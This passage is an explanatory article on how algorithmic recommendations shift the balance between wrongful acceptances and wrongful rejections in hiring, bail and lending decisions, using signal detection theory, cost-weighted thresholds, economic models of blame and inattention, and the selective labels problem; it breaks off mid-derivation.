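# How algorithmic recommendations change wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections in human selection decisions

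## The two kinds of selection error and how advice can change them

In a selection decision, an organisation accepts some people, projects or other cases and rejects the rest. Employers choose among applicants, banks among borrowers and funders among proposals, and judges decide which defendants to release before trial. These decision-makers must choose before they know how a case will turn out, and they can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a case they accept but should have rejected, such as an employee who cannot do the job or a defendant who commits a crime after release. A false rejection is a case they reject but should have accepted, such as a capable applicant who never gets an interview.

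Algorithms now advise on many of these decisions. Some give a score, such as an estimated probability that a borrower will default. Others recommend an action, such as hiring or not hiring an applicant. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) adds the option of making no recommendation. Algorithms often give both scores and recommendations. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for bail hearings, uses criminal history and age to calculate three risk scores. A fixed formula combines these scores with local tolerance for risk to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies how judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, used the tool, whose recommendations they could override.

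Algorithmic advice can lower one of the two errors while raising the other. The usual test of such advice, whether decisions become more accurate, does not show this because accuracy counts both errors together.

### Names for the errors

For a recruiter with one applicant, the possibilities are these:

| | Applicant is suitable | Applicant is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Recruiter accepts** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
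| **Recruiter rejects** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The columns depend on a benchmark for who counts as suitable. The benchmark may be a later outcome, such as job performance, or the judgment of an expert panel. In the bail study, Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision by what the arrestee would have done if released without cash bail. Changing the benchmark can move the same decision to a different cell.

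Many researchers use the statistical terms Type I and Type II for the two errors, but they don't agree on which is which. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring example, failing to hire a good worker is the Type I error and hiring a bad one is the Type II error. The January 2024 draft of *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, a study of tennis umpires by Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, instead reserves Type I for a wrongful acceptance, in which the umpire calls a ball in when it was out.

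"False positive" is also ambiguous, because its meaning depends on which decision or outcome is called positive. In hiring, a positive decision would naturally be an offer. In bail research, the positive is usually the restrictive decision or the bad outcome, so a false positive in the work of Ben-Michael and colleagues is an arrestee who received cash bail but would have caused no trouble without it. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 examination of a commercial risk score in Broward County, Florida, uses the same convention. It reports a false-positive rate of 32%, which is the share of people without a new offence in two years whom the tool had rated medium or high risk. A reader used to the hiring literature might mistake this rate of wrongful suspicion for a rate of wrongful release.

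From here on, a false acceptance means accepting what should have been rejected, and a false rejection means rejecting what should have been accepted, even where the original papers use other terms. Releasing a defendant before trial counts as acceptance, as does ruling a ball in.

### Discrimination and threshold

Advice may help the decision-maker tell suitable cases from unsuitable ones, which improves discrimination, or it may change how much doubt they tolerate before rejecting, which moves the decision threshold. Better discrimination can reduce both errors at once, but moving the threshold alone reduces one and increases the other.

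Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to studies of perception, measures the two effects separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list personnel selection among its uses. The theory supposes that each applicant leaves the recruiter with an impression of a certain strength. Suitable applicants make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the recruiter accepts everyone whose impression exceeds some cut-off, the criterion. Two rates then describe the recruiter's performance: H, the share of suitable applicants who get accepted (the hit rate), and F, the share of unsuitable applicants who do (the false-alarm rate). From these come the two measures:

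d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ is the distance between the average impressions that the two groups make. When it is zero, the recruiter cannot tell the groups apart. c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the groups. It is positive when the recruiter leans towards rejecting and negative when the recruiter leans towards accepting. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

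Economists tend to express the threshold as a probability instead, and the decision-maker rejects whenever the estimated chance of a bad outcome exceeds it. A cautious recruiter has a low threshold in this sense but a high c, so "stricter" and "more lenient" are less confusing descriptions of thresholds than "higher" and "lower".

Both measures assume that the impressions in each group follow a normal curve and that the two curves have the same spread. If they do not, d′ will change as the criterion moves, even though the overlap between the groups stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal-spread assumption as particularly suspect, and testing it requires graded ratings rather than plain accept-or-reject decisions. A participant who accepts every suitable candidate has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so researchers must adjust the rate by some convention. This happens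 often in experiments where each person makes only ten or twenty decisions.

The meaning of c can also differ between studies. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to the advice rather than the cases, so a negative c there means a general readiness to accept what the AI proposes. A recruiter who followed every "reject" from a very strict algorithm would have a negative c in that sense but a positive c in the sense used here.

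### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 200 of them are suitable. Working alone, a recruiter accepts 60% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones. After the firm introduces an algorithm that recommends whom to hire or reject, the rates fall to 50% and 12%.

| | Recruiter alone | Recruiter with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants accepted | 120 | 100 |
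| False rejections | 80 | 100 |
| False acceptances | 160 | 96 |
| Correct decisions | 76.0% | 80.4% |
| d′ | 1.095 | 1.175 |
| c | 0.29 | 0.59 |

For the unaided recruiter, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842. Their difference is d′, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, is c.

The advice mainly makes the recruiter stricter, and only slightly better at telling applicants apart. Accuracy rises by more than four percentage points, but false rejections rise by a quarter. If the threshold had moved just as far and the recruiter had become no better at telling applicants apart, the model predicts about 103 false rejections and 103 false acceptances, for an accuracy of 79.4%. If the recruiter had improved at telling applicants apart but kept the old threshold, both errors would have fallen, to about 77 false rejections and 151 false acceptances, and accuracy would have reached only 77.2%.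 Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the stricter threshold, which the firm could have adopted without buying an algorithm.

The apparent size of the change also depends on the denominator. Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish between errors measured as a share of all cases, of people with a given true outcome, and of people who received a given decision. In the example, false rejections rise from 8% to 10% of all applicants, from 40% to 50% of suitable applicants, and from 11% to 12% of rejected applicants. The share of unsuitable people among the firm's new employees falls from 57% to 49%. An employer that judges the algorithm by how its new employees perform will see only this fall, because it seldom learns how rejected applicants would have performed (the problem of selective labels).

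The example is invented, but an experiment shows that recommendations can move people's thresholds without a detectable change in how well they discriminate between cases. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 British participants sets of sixteen words and asked whether a given theme was present. Each set had a known answer and contained misleading cues. Some participants worked alone, some saw a yes-or-no recommendation, with or without further help, and some could explore the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation. The AI output came from GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the experimenters fixed its accuracy at 70%.

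Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion, c, did. Compared with participants who worked alone, those who saw only a recommendation had a c 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation had a c 0.34 lower. Both groups needed less evidence before saying that the theme was there. The tool without recommendations did not shift c significantly. For the unaided recruiter above, a fall of 0.19 in c would reduce false rejections from 80 to about 66 and increase false acceptances from 160 to about 206.

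The shift was towards leniency, the opposite of the shift in the hiring example, so the format of a recommendation does not in itself make people stricter. Each participant judged only twenty puzzles, so individual estimates of d′ are coarse and the study could have missed a small gain in discrimination. Benk and Miller also report that participants who knew more about the task had better discrimination but no steadier criterion. They conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but results from lay participants solving word puzzles are weak evidence for that.

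Algorithms have their own acceptance thresholds. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment AI, includes a task of finding related profiles, with labels checked by human-resources reviewers. The systems found between 17% and 79% of the true matches, and those that found more also tended to accept more false ones. Two recommendation tools may therefore differ mainly in how readily they accept profiles, so a firm that chooses between them is also choosing a balance between wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections.

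### What each error costs

The recruiter's advice removed 64 false acceptances and added 20 false rejections. Whether this helped the firm depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The firm is worse off if a false rejection does more than 3.2 times (64/20) as much harm as a false acceptance. If the two are equally harmful, the advice is a clear gain. It might well be a loss for a hospital short of nurses, where a poor hire can leave during probation but an empty post closes beds.

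Ben-Michael and colleagues weigh the two errors separately in their evaluation of bail advice. They give a wrongful release a weight of one and vary the weight on needless cash bail. They then find the range of weights for which the data can rule out that judges do better alone, or that they do better with the tool. This is more transparent than reporting a single accuracy figure, which implicitly weights the two errors equally.

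Costs also determine where the threshold ought to be. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive the rule for a judge who must jail or release. Let p be the probability that the defendant will offend or fail to appear. Release has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false acceptance, and jail has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false rejection. The two are equal at

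p* = cost of false rejection / (cost of false rejection + cost of false acceptance)

and the judge should jail only when p exceeds p*. Equal costs put the threshold at 50%. A ratio of 3.2 puts it at 76%, which for a recruiter means accepting anyone with at least a 24% chance of being suitable. The same paper asks what happens when people find a mistake more painful because they made it against a recommendation, which shifts the threshold away from this optimum.

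One can also work backwards from a recruiter's behaviour to the costs that would justify it. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, a criterion is optimal when c × d′ equals the natural logarithm of [(unsuitable applicants / suitable applicants) × (cost of false acceptance / cost of false rejection)]. The unaided recruiter's criterion is optimal if a false rejection costs 2.9 times as much as a false acceptance. With advice, the implied ratio is 2.0. Without anyone at the firm having decided on the change, the recruiter now behaves as if losing a good applicant mattered about a third less relative to accepting an unsuitable one.

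If 2.9 was the firm's true ratio, the advice barely reduces total losses, from 392 to 386 in units of one false acceptance. With the same gain in discrimination and a threshold suited to that ratio, losses would have fallen to 374, so the extra strictness removed about two thirds of the possible benefit.

### Base rates and fixed numbers of places

The base rate, the share of applicants who are suitable, determines how many errors of each kind a given pair of rates produces. If 200 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a recruiter who rejected everybody would be right 80% of the time, almost as often as the recruiter with advice. To maximize accuracy, a recruiter with the same discrimination as the unaided recruiter would need a c of about 1.27. This recruiter would reject 153 of the 200 suitable applicants and be right 82% of the time.

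If 500 of the 1,000 are suitable instead and the recruiter's rates stay the same, advice raises false rejections from 200 to 250, lowers false acceptances from 100 to 60, and reduces accuracy from 70% to 69%. The advice has the same effect on d′ and c as before, but it is now harmful even if both kinds of error are equally bad. A trial in a pool where few people are suitable may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of advice in a pool where many are.

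Base rates affect how readily people accept a case, as well as the arithmetic of errors. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake identity documents, participants who saw few mismatches adopted a more liberal criterion than those who saw more, with no detectable difference in sensitivity (d′). If an employer introduces an algorithm just as its applicant pool changes, a shift in the recruiters' threshold could therefore come from the algorithm or the new pool. How well a selector appears to perform also depends on how obviously unsuitable the unsuitable candidates are. On another matching task in *EHR-Bench*, the AI systems rejected at least 99.5% of false matches that crossed categories, but only 5% to 23% of those within a category.

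All of this assumes that the recruiter may accept as many people as seem good enough. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) separates that situation, a fixed eligibility standard, from selection under a binding limit on capacity, where the threshold must adjust until the right number of cases clears it. A fixed number of places ties the two errors together exactly:

false rejections = false acceptances + suitable applicants − places

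A manager who must hire exactly five people from a pool with eight suitable applicants has to reject at least three suitable ones. Each unsuitable hire adds another false rejection, so two bad hires mean five false rejections. The manager cannot become stricter overall, because rejecting one applicant means accepting another. Advice can therefore reduce errors only by improving the choice of people, and when it does, false acceptances and false rejections fall by the same number. If the firm in the worked example had been required to fill exactly 280 posts, the number its recruiter filled without advice, the gain in d′ would have removed about five errors of each kind.

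If participants in an experiment must hire exactly five candidates, the experiment can detect a change in discrimination but not a general shift towards rejection, because the number of rejections is fixed. Real employers often fall somewhere between having a fixed quota and having none. They have a target for the year, but they can leave a post empty or readvertise it when nobody seems good enough, and a run of "reject" recommendations may make them more willing to do so.

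## Models of how a recommendation shifts the decision threshold

A manager who sees an algorithm's "reject" recommendation may turn the applicant down because the recommendation is evidence about the applicant, because hiring against it feels risky, or because a closer look no longer seems worth the time. Economists have modelled each of these responses. People often follow the advice in all of the models, but the models differ on which error becomes more common as a result and on what an employer could do about it.

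### Advice as information

In the simplest model a recommendation is one more piece of evidence, like a reference from a former employer. The manager combines it with everything else by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and rejects the applicant if the probability of a bad outcome exceeds the optimal threshold from the previous section,

p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

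where c_I is the cost of a false rejection and c_II the cost of a false acceptance. The threshold depends only on the two costs, so advice cannot move it. Advice changes only the probability that the manager compares with it.

Suppose that 30% of applicants are unsuitable, so the odds that an applicant is unsuitable are 3:7. The algorithm recommends rejecting 80% of unsuitable applicants and 20% of suitable ones. A "reject" recommendation is four times as likely for an unsuitable applicant, so it raises the odds to 12:7, a probability of 63%. The manager then interviews the applicant, who does well. If good interviews are half as common among unsuitable applicants as among suitable ones, the odds fall to 6:7, or 46%. When wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the manager should override the algorithm and hire the applicant.

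Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if the interview result and the algorithm's recommendation are unrelated among equally suitable applicants. If both reflect the same polished CV, the manager counts the CV twice.

Good advice, used correctly, can still increase one type of error. Suppose that among 1,000 such applicants, 80% of the suitable ones and 40% of the unsuitable ones interview well. A manager with no algorithm hires everyone who interviews well, producing 140 false rejections and 120 false acceptances. A manager with the advice rejects only applicants who interview badly and have a "reject" recommendation. False rejections fall to 28, but false acceptances rise to 156 because the manager now also hires unsuitable applicants who interview badly but have an "accept" recommendation. Total errors fall from 260 to 184, so the firm gains if both types of error have equal costs.

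Under this model, a strict algorithm need not make the manager strict. If an algorithm recommended rejecting 95% of unsuitable applicants and half of the suitable ones, a "reject" recommendation would be weak evidence. It would raise the odds that an applicant is unsuitable only from 3:7 to 5.7:7, a 45% probability, so a manager who knew nothing else about the applicant should hire them. But the manager has to know the algorithm's error rates to make this correction. McLaughlin and Spiess list a likely misreading, in which the manager assumes the recommendation is the decision the algorithm would make on its own.

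*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses a rational Bayesian agent as a benchmark. The agent sees both a person's independent judgment and a model's prediction, and its performance is the best that a person choosing between the two could reach. If the agent interprets the prediction correctly, seeing it can't raise the agent's expected losses, because the agent is free to ignore it. Any model in which advice does harm must therefore drop at least one of these assumptions.

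### Mistakes made against advice

In their paper on recommendation-dependent preferences, McLaughlin and Spiess keep the Bayesian updating and change what the manager cares about. The firm loses c_I from a false rejection and c_II from a false acceptance, whatever the algorithm recommended. The manager feels an additional loss, Δ_I or Δ_II, when the mistake went against the advice:

| Manager's loss | Algorithm said "accept" | Algorithm said "reject" |
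|---|---|---|
| False rejection | c_I + Δ_I | c_I |
| False acceptance | c_II | c_II + Δ_II |

Let p be the probability of a bad outcome after the manager has taken everything into account, including the advice. If the algorithm said "reject", hiring has an expected cost to the manager of p × (c_II + Δ_II), and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. The manager is indifferent when the two are equal. The same comparison after "accept" gives a different answer, so there are now two thresholds:

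after "reject": p = c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

after "accept": p = (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

The recommendation therefore helps the firm by changing the manager's estimate of the risk, but it also changes how much risk the manager will tolerate, which does not help the firm.

With Δ_II = 1, a "reject" recommendation lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3, so the manager turns down the earlier applicant, who has a 46% chance of being a bad hire. The firm's expected loss is 0.46 from hiring this applicant and 0.54 from rejecting them, but the manager expects to feel a loss of 0.92 from hiring. Any Δ_II above about 0.17, or 17% of the loss from the mistake itself, is enough to change the decision from hiring to rejecting.

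Across the pool of 1,000 the penalty has a large effect:

| | Interview only | Advice as information | Advice with Δ_II = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections | 140 | 28 | 140 |
| False acceptances | 120 | 156 | 60 |
| All errors | 260 | 184 | 200 |

In the last column, the manager always follows the algorithm's recommendation, so the interviews still take place but no longer change any decisions. This manager makes 112 more false rejections and 96 fewer false acceptances than the manager who treats advice as information. A firm that compared its results before and after buying the algorithm would see an improvement, because false acceptances halved and false rejections did not change. It would not see that a less worried manager with the same algorithm would have hired 112 more suitable people.

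McLaughlin and Spiess prove the general versions of these results. For a given algorithm, a larger Δ never makes the manager less likely to follow the corresponding recommendation, and it never reduces the firm's expected losses. The harm arises because the manager's private information from the interview stops affecting the decision. In an extreme case, where the penalties are high and the algorithm has much less information than the manager, the firm does better with no advice. The penalties do not affect a manager who is certain about the applicant, because that manager sees no risk of making a mistake.

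The penalty usually changes the mix of errors much more than their total. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the manager and the algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, and the case turns out badly if the two add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends rejection whenever its number is above one half. With equal costs of 1 and no penalty, their formulas imply that false rejections and false acceptances each make up 6.25% of all cases. Setting the penalty, Δ_II, to 1 raises false rejections to 8.7% and lowers false acceptances to 4.5%, so the total rises only from 12.5% to 13.2%. The total changes little because the cases that switch to rejection are close calls, and avoided false acceptances offset most of the added false rejections.

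If the manager fears a penalty only for hiring against a "reject", false rejections rise and false acceptances fall. If the manager fears a penalty only for rejecting against an "accept", false acceptances rise and false rejections fall. With Δ_I = 1 and equal costs, the threshold after an "accept" rises to 2/3, so the manager also hires people whose chance of being unsuitable is between 50% and 67%. When both deviations are penalised, the manager follows both kinds of recommendation more often, and the balance of false acceptances and false rejections moves towards the algorithm's own.

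### Where the penalty might come from

One justification comes from how institutions review bad outcomes. These often trigger an audit or a complaint, and if the decision-maker went against the recommendation, the first question is likely to be why. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that the treatment followed accepted norms. A hiring manager can more easily explain a disappointing employee if every assessment was favourable than if the software advised against the hire.

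Such scrutiny falls mainly on false acceptances. Because the outcomes of rejected cases stay hidden, a person who rejects a good case against advice seldom has to answer for it. This makes Δ_II larger than Δ_I, so the model predicts more false rejections. McLaughlin and Spiess use this argument to motivate their assumption but do not test it. They cite Alex Albright's research on bail decisions, which separates the effect of a recommendation from the information behind it.

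Psychology supplies another justification. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, people judge outcomes against a reference point, and losses relative to that point weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. McLaughlin and Spiess take the reference point to be the result that the manager would have got by following the advice. If losses count λ times as much as gains, with λ greater than 1, the manager behaves exactly as in their model with

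Δ_I = (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II

With λ = 2 and equal costs of 1, both penalties equal 1, which gives the thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 used above. McLaughlin and Spiess observe that Δ_II is the larger penalty when a false acceptance is the costlier error, which they think is usual. Even then, loss aversion does not make managers follow "reject" more readily than "accept". Without a penalty, the threshold expressed as odds is c_I : c_II. Loss aversion divides these odds by λ after "reject" and multiplies them by λ after "accept", so the shift is equally large in both directions whatever the costs. A consistent lean towards "reject" would need another cause, such as one-sided blame.

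The two justifications also imply different remedies. An employer could reduce blame by no longer singling out overrides when it reviews bad hires, but that would do little for a manager who privately hates having overridden a correct recommendation.

A variant of the model attaches a cost to every override, even a correct one, such as a form the manager must fill in. If overriding a "reject" costs d, the threshold after "reject" becomes (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II), or zero if that is negative. With equal error costs of 1, d = 1/2 lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/4. Once d reaches 1, the manager follows "reject" even for an applicant who is certain to be suitable. Penalties for mistakes alone never have this effect. Paperwork could therefore cause false rejections among the most obviously suitable people.

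A risk score can have the same effects without an explicit recommendation. A manager who sees only the score may read anything above the usual threshold as "reject" and fear the consequences of hiring that person. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that if managers are afraid to override a "reject", an algorithm that gives explicit recommendations should recommend rejection less often. Designers can also withhold recommendations or scores in borderline cases.

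### Advice that reduces effort

In the models so far, the manager examines each case equally carefully with or without the algorithm. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans drop that assumption in a 2020 paper on who should hold authority when people and AI decide together. According to Miller's (2020) account for Stanford's business school, they are concerned that people gather information partly because their decisions depend on it. If an algorithm will usually make the decision, people have less reason to gather information. An organisation may therefore do better to leave a person in charge even when the algorithm makes better decisions, and a more accurate algorithm can leave the organisation worse off.

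One of their designs is an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations conflict with its users' preferences. In Miller's example, hiring managers who favour applicants like themselves receive unbiased advice that they dislike, so they read every application carefully to build a case against the advice. The firm gets their effort, but also the biased decisions they were trying to justify.

Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, puts the argument in a simple mathematical model. A recruiter sees a machine's signal and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability that the candidate is good. The recruiter can decide on that basis or make an effort to learn the truth, which reduces the payoff by C, where C is less than one half. A correct decision is worth 1, so the effort is worthwhile only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the recruiter follows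 the machine without examining the candidate.

A more precise machine moves the estimated probability that a candidate is good closer to 0 or 1 for more candidates, so the recruiter examines fewer of them. Joint accuracy is perfect both when the machine is useless, because the recruiter checks everyone, and when it is perfect, because no checks are needed. Between these extremes, some errors get through. Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.2. In Dell'Acqua's formulas, if the machine alone would be right 75% of the time, the recruiter skips the check for 40% of candidates and joint accuracy drops from 100% to 96%. If the machine is right 97% of the time, joint accuracy rises to about 99%, although the recruiter examines only about one candidate in seventeen.

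Dell'Acqua gives hiring and rejecting the same payoffs, so in this example the two errors are equally common. When few candidates are good, wrongful rejections become more common than wrongful hires. With 1,000 candidates, of whom 200 are good, an effort cost of 0.1 and the same 75% machine, the recruiter wrongly rejects about 19 good candidates without assessing them and wrongly hires fewer than one bad candidate. The recruiter skips the assessment when a candidate's chance of being good is below 10% or above 90%. A mildly unfavourable signal is enough to push the chance below 10%, but only an extremely favourable one lifts it above 90%. Suitable cases are the minority in most recruitment and grant competitions, so the model predicts that inattention there will mainly cause wrongful rejections.

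In Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters who underestimate the algorithm keep checking when a better-informed recruiter would stop, and the extra checking never makes their decisions worse. This result depends on the assumption that a check always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption rules out the familiar case of an overconfident recruiter who overrides good advice with a worse judgment. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also makes effort depend on what workers believe about the AI, so a more capable system may or may not improve joint results.

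### Paying people to check

In a slightly different model, from *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), checking is a search for the algorithm's errors. A person who makes effort e catches an AI error with probability q(e) and otherwise submits the AI's answer unchanged, so a fraction 1 − q(e) of the algorithm's errors remains. The hiring algorithm from the earlier example would alone make 140 false rejections and 60 false acceptances. If the manager catches 60% of these errors, 56 false rejections and 24 false acceptances remain. If the manager pays less attention and catches only 30%, both rise in the same proportion, to 98 and 42.

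The paper's main result is that if payment depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the cost of sustaining any effort from workers grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Suppose a check costs a worker the equivalent of £1 and always finds the error if there is one. If the algorithm errs in 20% of cases, the worker needs a bonus of £5 for each correct decision to make checking worthwhile. If it errs in 2% of cases, the bonus must be £50. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a firm facing this paradox may sensibly choose a less reliable AI, or give up on oversight and accept the occasional failure.

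A general model of AI errors leaves out a complication in selection decisions. An employer can reward a manager for catching a mistaken "accept", because the bad hire would have shown up in the results. It usually cannot reward the manager for catching a mistaken "reject", because without a record of overrides it cannot tell a good applicant hired against the algorithm's recommendation from one the algorithm would have accepted. A bonus based on new employees' performance therefore encourages managers to check the applicants the algorithm recommends. They scrutinize applicants marked "reject" less, so false rejections go uncorrected.

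### Does less checking mean worse decisions?

Dell'Acqua's result depends on how much effort a check takes. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a decision-maker who receives advice and then chooses how much more to find out. The effort this takes depends on how much uncertainty the search removes, but they measure only the quality of the final decision. They prove that if there are only two possibilities, such as suitable and unsuitable, advice never lowers average decision quality, even when it makes people search less.

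A manager in this model investigates an applicant until the estimated chance that the applicant is suitable falls to, say, 20% or rises to 80%. Advice that moves the manager's initial estimate from 50% to 30% does not change these stopping points. Advice that moves it to 10% ends the investigation at once, but leaves the manager surer than investigating would have. Dell'Acqua's recruiter, by contrast, would have gone from 10% to certainty by looking, so stopping early means giving up that certainty.

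Even in this more favourable model, advice can increase one type of error. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. A manager with the stopping points above hires 500 people and rejects 500, with 100 mistakes in each group. Now an algorithm recommends rejecting 200 applicants, of whom only 10% are suitable. Of the remaining 800, 60% are suitable. The manager rejects the 200 without investigating them and investigates the rest as before. False rejections fall to about 73, but false acceptances rise to about 107. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) similarly conclude that machine input can improve the overall accuracy of people with limited attention while changing the kind of error they make.

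The reassuring theorem fails when there are more than two possibilities. Chen and colleagues describe a treatment that helps low-risk patients a little and severely ill patients a great deal, but harms a third group. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to cancel tests that would have led to a better decision. They also show that, where such harm is possible, decision quality can first fall and then rise as the advice becomes more informative, much as in Dell'Acqua's model. Hiring often has more than two possibilities too, since an applicant may be unsuitable, competent or outstanding.

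The most suitable assumption about effort depends on the stage of selection. Reading a file takes about the same time however doubtful the candidate is, which is closer to Dell'Acqua's assumption of fixed effort. A long interview, where the manager can ask a few more questions or stop, is closer to Chen and colleagues' assumption. Reduced effort is therefore probably most dangerous in the first sift, when a recruiter decides whether to read a file at all.

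### Telling the explanations apart in data

All of these models are consistent with a manager following the advice. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary something other than the advice or measure something besides the decision.

| Test | Information | Blame | Less effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask managers for their estimate of the risk, and find the level at which they reject | Same after either recommendation | Lower after "reject" than after "accept" | Same after either recommendation |
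| Reveal the advice only after managers have finished examining the case | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect disappears |
| Keep overrides out of managers' records | No change | Effect weakens | No change |
| Add a "reject" label to a score that managers can already see | No change | More rejections | No change, unless the label discourages checking |

Researchers need managers' stated risks because blame and excessive trust can produce the same decisions. Suppose a manager with no fear of blame believes that "reject" is eight times as likely for unsuitable applicants as for suitable ones, when the true figure is four. The manager then puts the odds that the applicant who interviewed well is a bad hire at 12:7, and rejects. With equal costs, blame of Δ_II = 1 has the same effect on decisions as doubling the perceived strength of every "reject". Only the stated risk, 63% from the manager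 who trusts too much and 46% from one who fears blame, distinguishes the two explanations, and it can't do so reliably if managers adjust their stated risks to justify their decisions.

Asymmetric compliance is weaker evidence of blame than it seems, because a manager who used recommendations only as information would also follow some more often than others. A "reject" from the strict algorithm described earlier is weak evidence about a candidate, while an "accept" is strong evidence, so this manager would comply with them at different rates. A shift in the signal-detection criterion is also ambiguous. After a "reject", any sensible manager requires a better interview before hiring, so the criterion measured on interview impressions becomes stricter even though the manager tolerates the same risk.

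Inattention shortens the time spent on each case, but blame can too, because a manager who will reject the applicant whatever happens in the interview has little reason to hold one. Time spent therefore does not distinguish the two explanations either. The order in which people see the advice and form their own judgment is more useful. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they saw it at the start than when they first recorded their own judgment, and suggest that these results may reflect recommendation-dependent preferences. But their model does not explain the difference, since its thresholds are the same whichever piece of evidence comes first. The finding fits reduced effort better, unless recording a first judgment makes that judgment the new reference point.

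The pattern of errors can also help distinguish fear of blame from inattention, if the comparison is with people who use the same advice attentively and without fear of blame. Fear of being blamed for hiring someone against a "reject" recommendation raises false rejections and lowers false acceptances. Inattention may also raise false rejections much more than false acceptances when suitable candidates are rare, but it gives no reason for false acceptances to fall.

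When an algorithm turns a continuous score into a recommendation, researchers can compare cases just on either side of the cut-off. Defendants whose scores differ by a single point pose almost the same risk, but only those on one side are recommended for release. If judges see the scores and the recommendation affects them only through the information it gives, they should release both groups at almost the same rate. If the recommendation changes how much blame judges expect for a mistake, the release rate should jump at the cut-off.

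## Measuring mistakes when rejected candidates leave no record

Court records show which released defendants went on to offend, but they cannot show what detained defendants would have done if released. Likewise, an employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. The "labels" are the outcomes, which are known only for cases that a person has already selected.

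False rejections, unlike false acceptances, leave no evidence of the mistake. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working for a microlending company that wanted to test an algorithm on its loan officers' past decisions. When the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the repayment record showed which of them was right. When the algorithm would have granted a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. D'Amour adds that a bad loan mainly hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant. The lender therefore has little reason to look for wrongful refusals.

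### Better hires and more false rejections

A firm receives 100 applications a year. It buys a screening algorithm, and its records for the years before and after look like this:

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants hired | 40 | 30 |
| Hires who do well | 28 | 24 |
| Hires who do badly (false acceptances) | 12 | 6 |
| Share of hires who do well | 70% | 80% |
| Applicants rejected | 60 | 70 |
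| Suitable applicants among them (false rejections) | unknown | unknown |

The firm now makes half as many bad hires, but it also hires four fewer good people. If each year's pool contained 40 suitable applicants, false rejections rose from 12 to 16. If each contained 80, they rose from 52 to 56. The firm doesn't know how many suitable applicants it had, but false rejections rose by four if the number was the same in both years. If the number instead fell from 40 to 36, false rejections stayed at 12, and the firm hired fewer good people because the pool contained fewer, not because of the algorithm.

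An analyst might estimate how well rejected candidates would have performed by assuming they would have done as well as employees with similar applications. This fails if the recruiter rejected people for something the files do not contain, such as a rude phone call. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to misleading evaluations of algorithms. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can get an exact answer from the files only by assuming that selection was as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that all of them had some chance of acceptance. If decision-makers know more than the files contain, the analyst can calculate only a range of possible answers.

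The second condition often fails too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people whom every decision-maker readily rejects never appear in the labelled data.

### Showing the advice at random

In the firm's example, we know the change in false rejections if the two pools are equally good. Ben-Michael and colleagues' trial in Dane County created such pools by randomising whether the judge saw the risk tool's recommendation in each case. The cases with and without the recommendation should therefore contain the same share of people who would have behaved well if released.

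Call this share S. Every suitable person is either a false rejection (FR) or a correct acceptance (CA), so, measuring both as shares of all cases,

S = FR(with advice) + CA(with advice) = FR(without) + CA(without)

and therefore

FR(with advice) − FR(without) = −[CA(with advice) − CA(without)]

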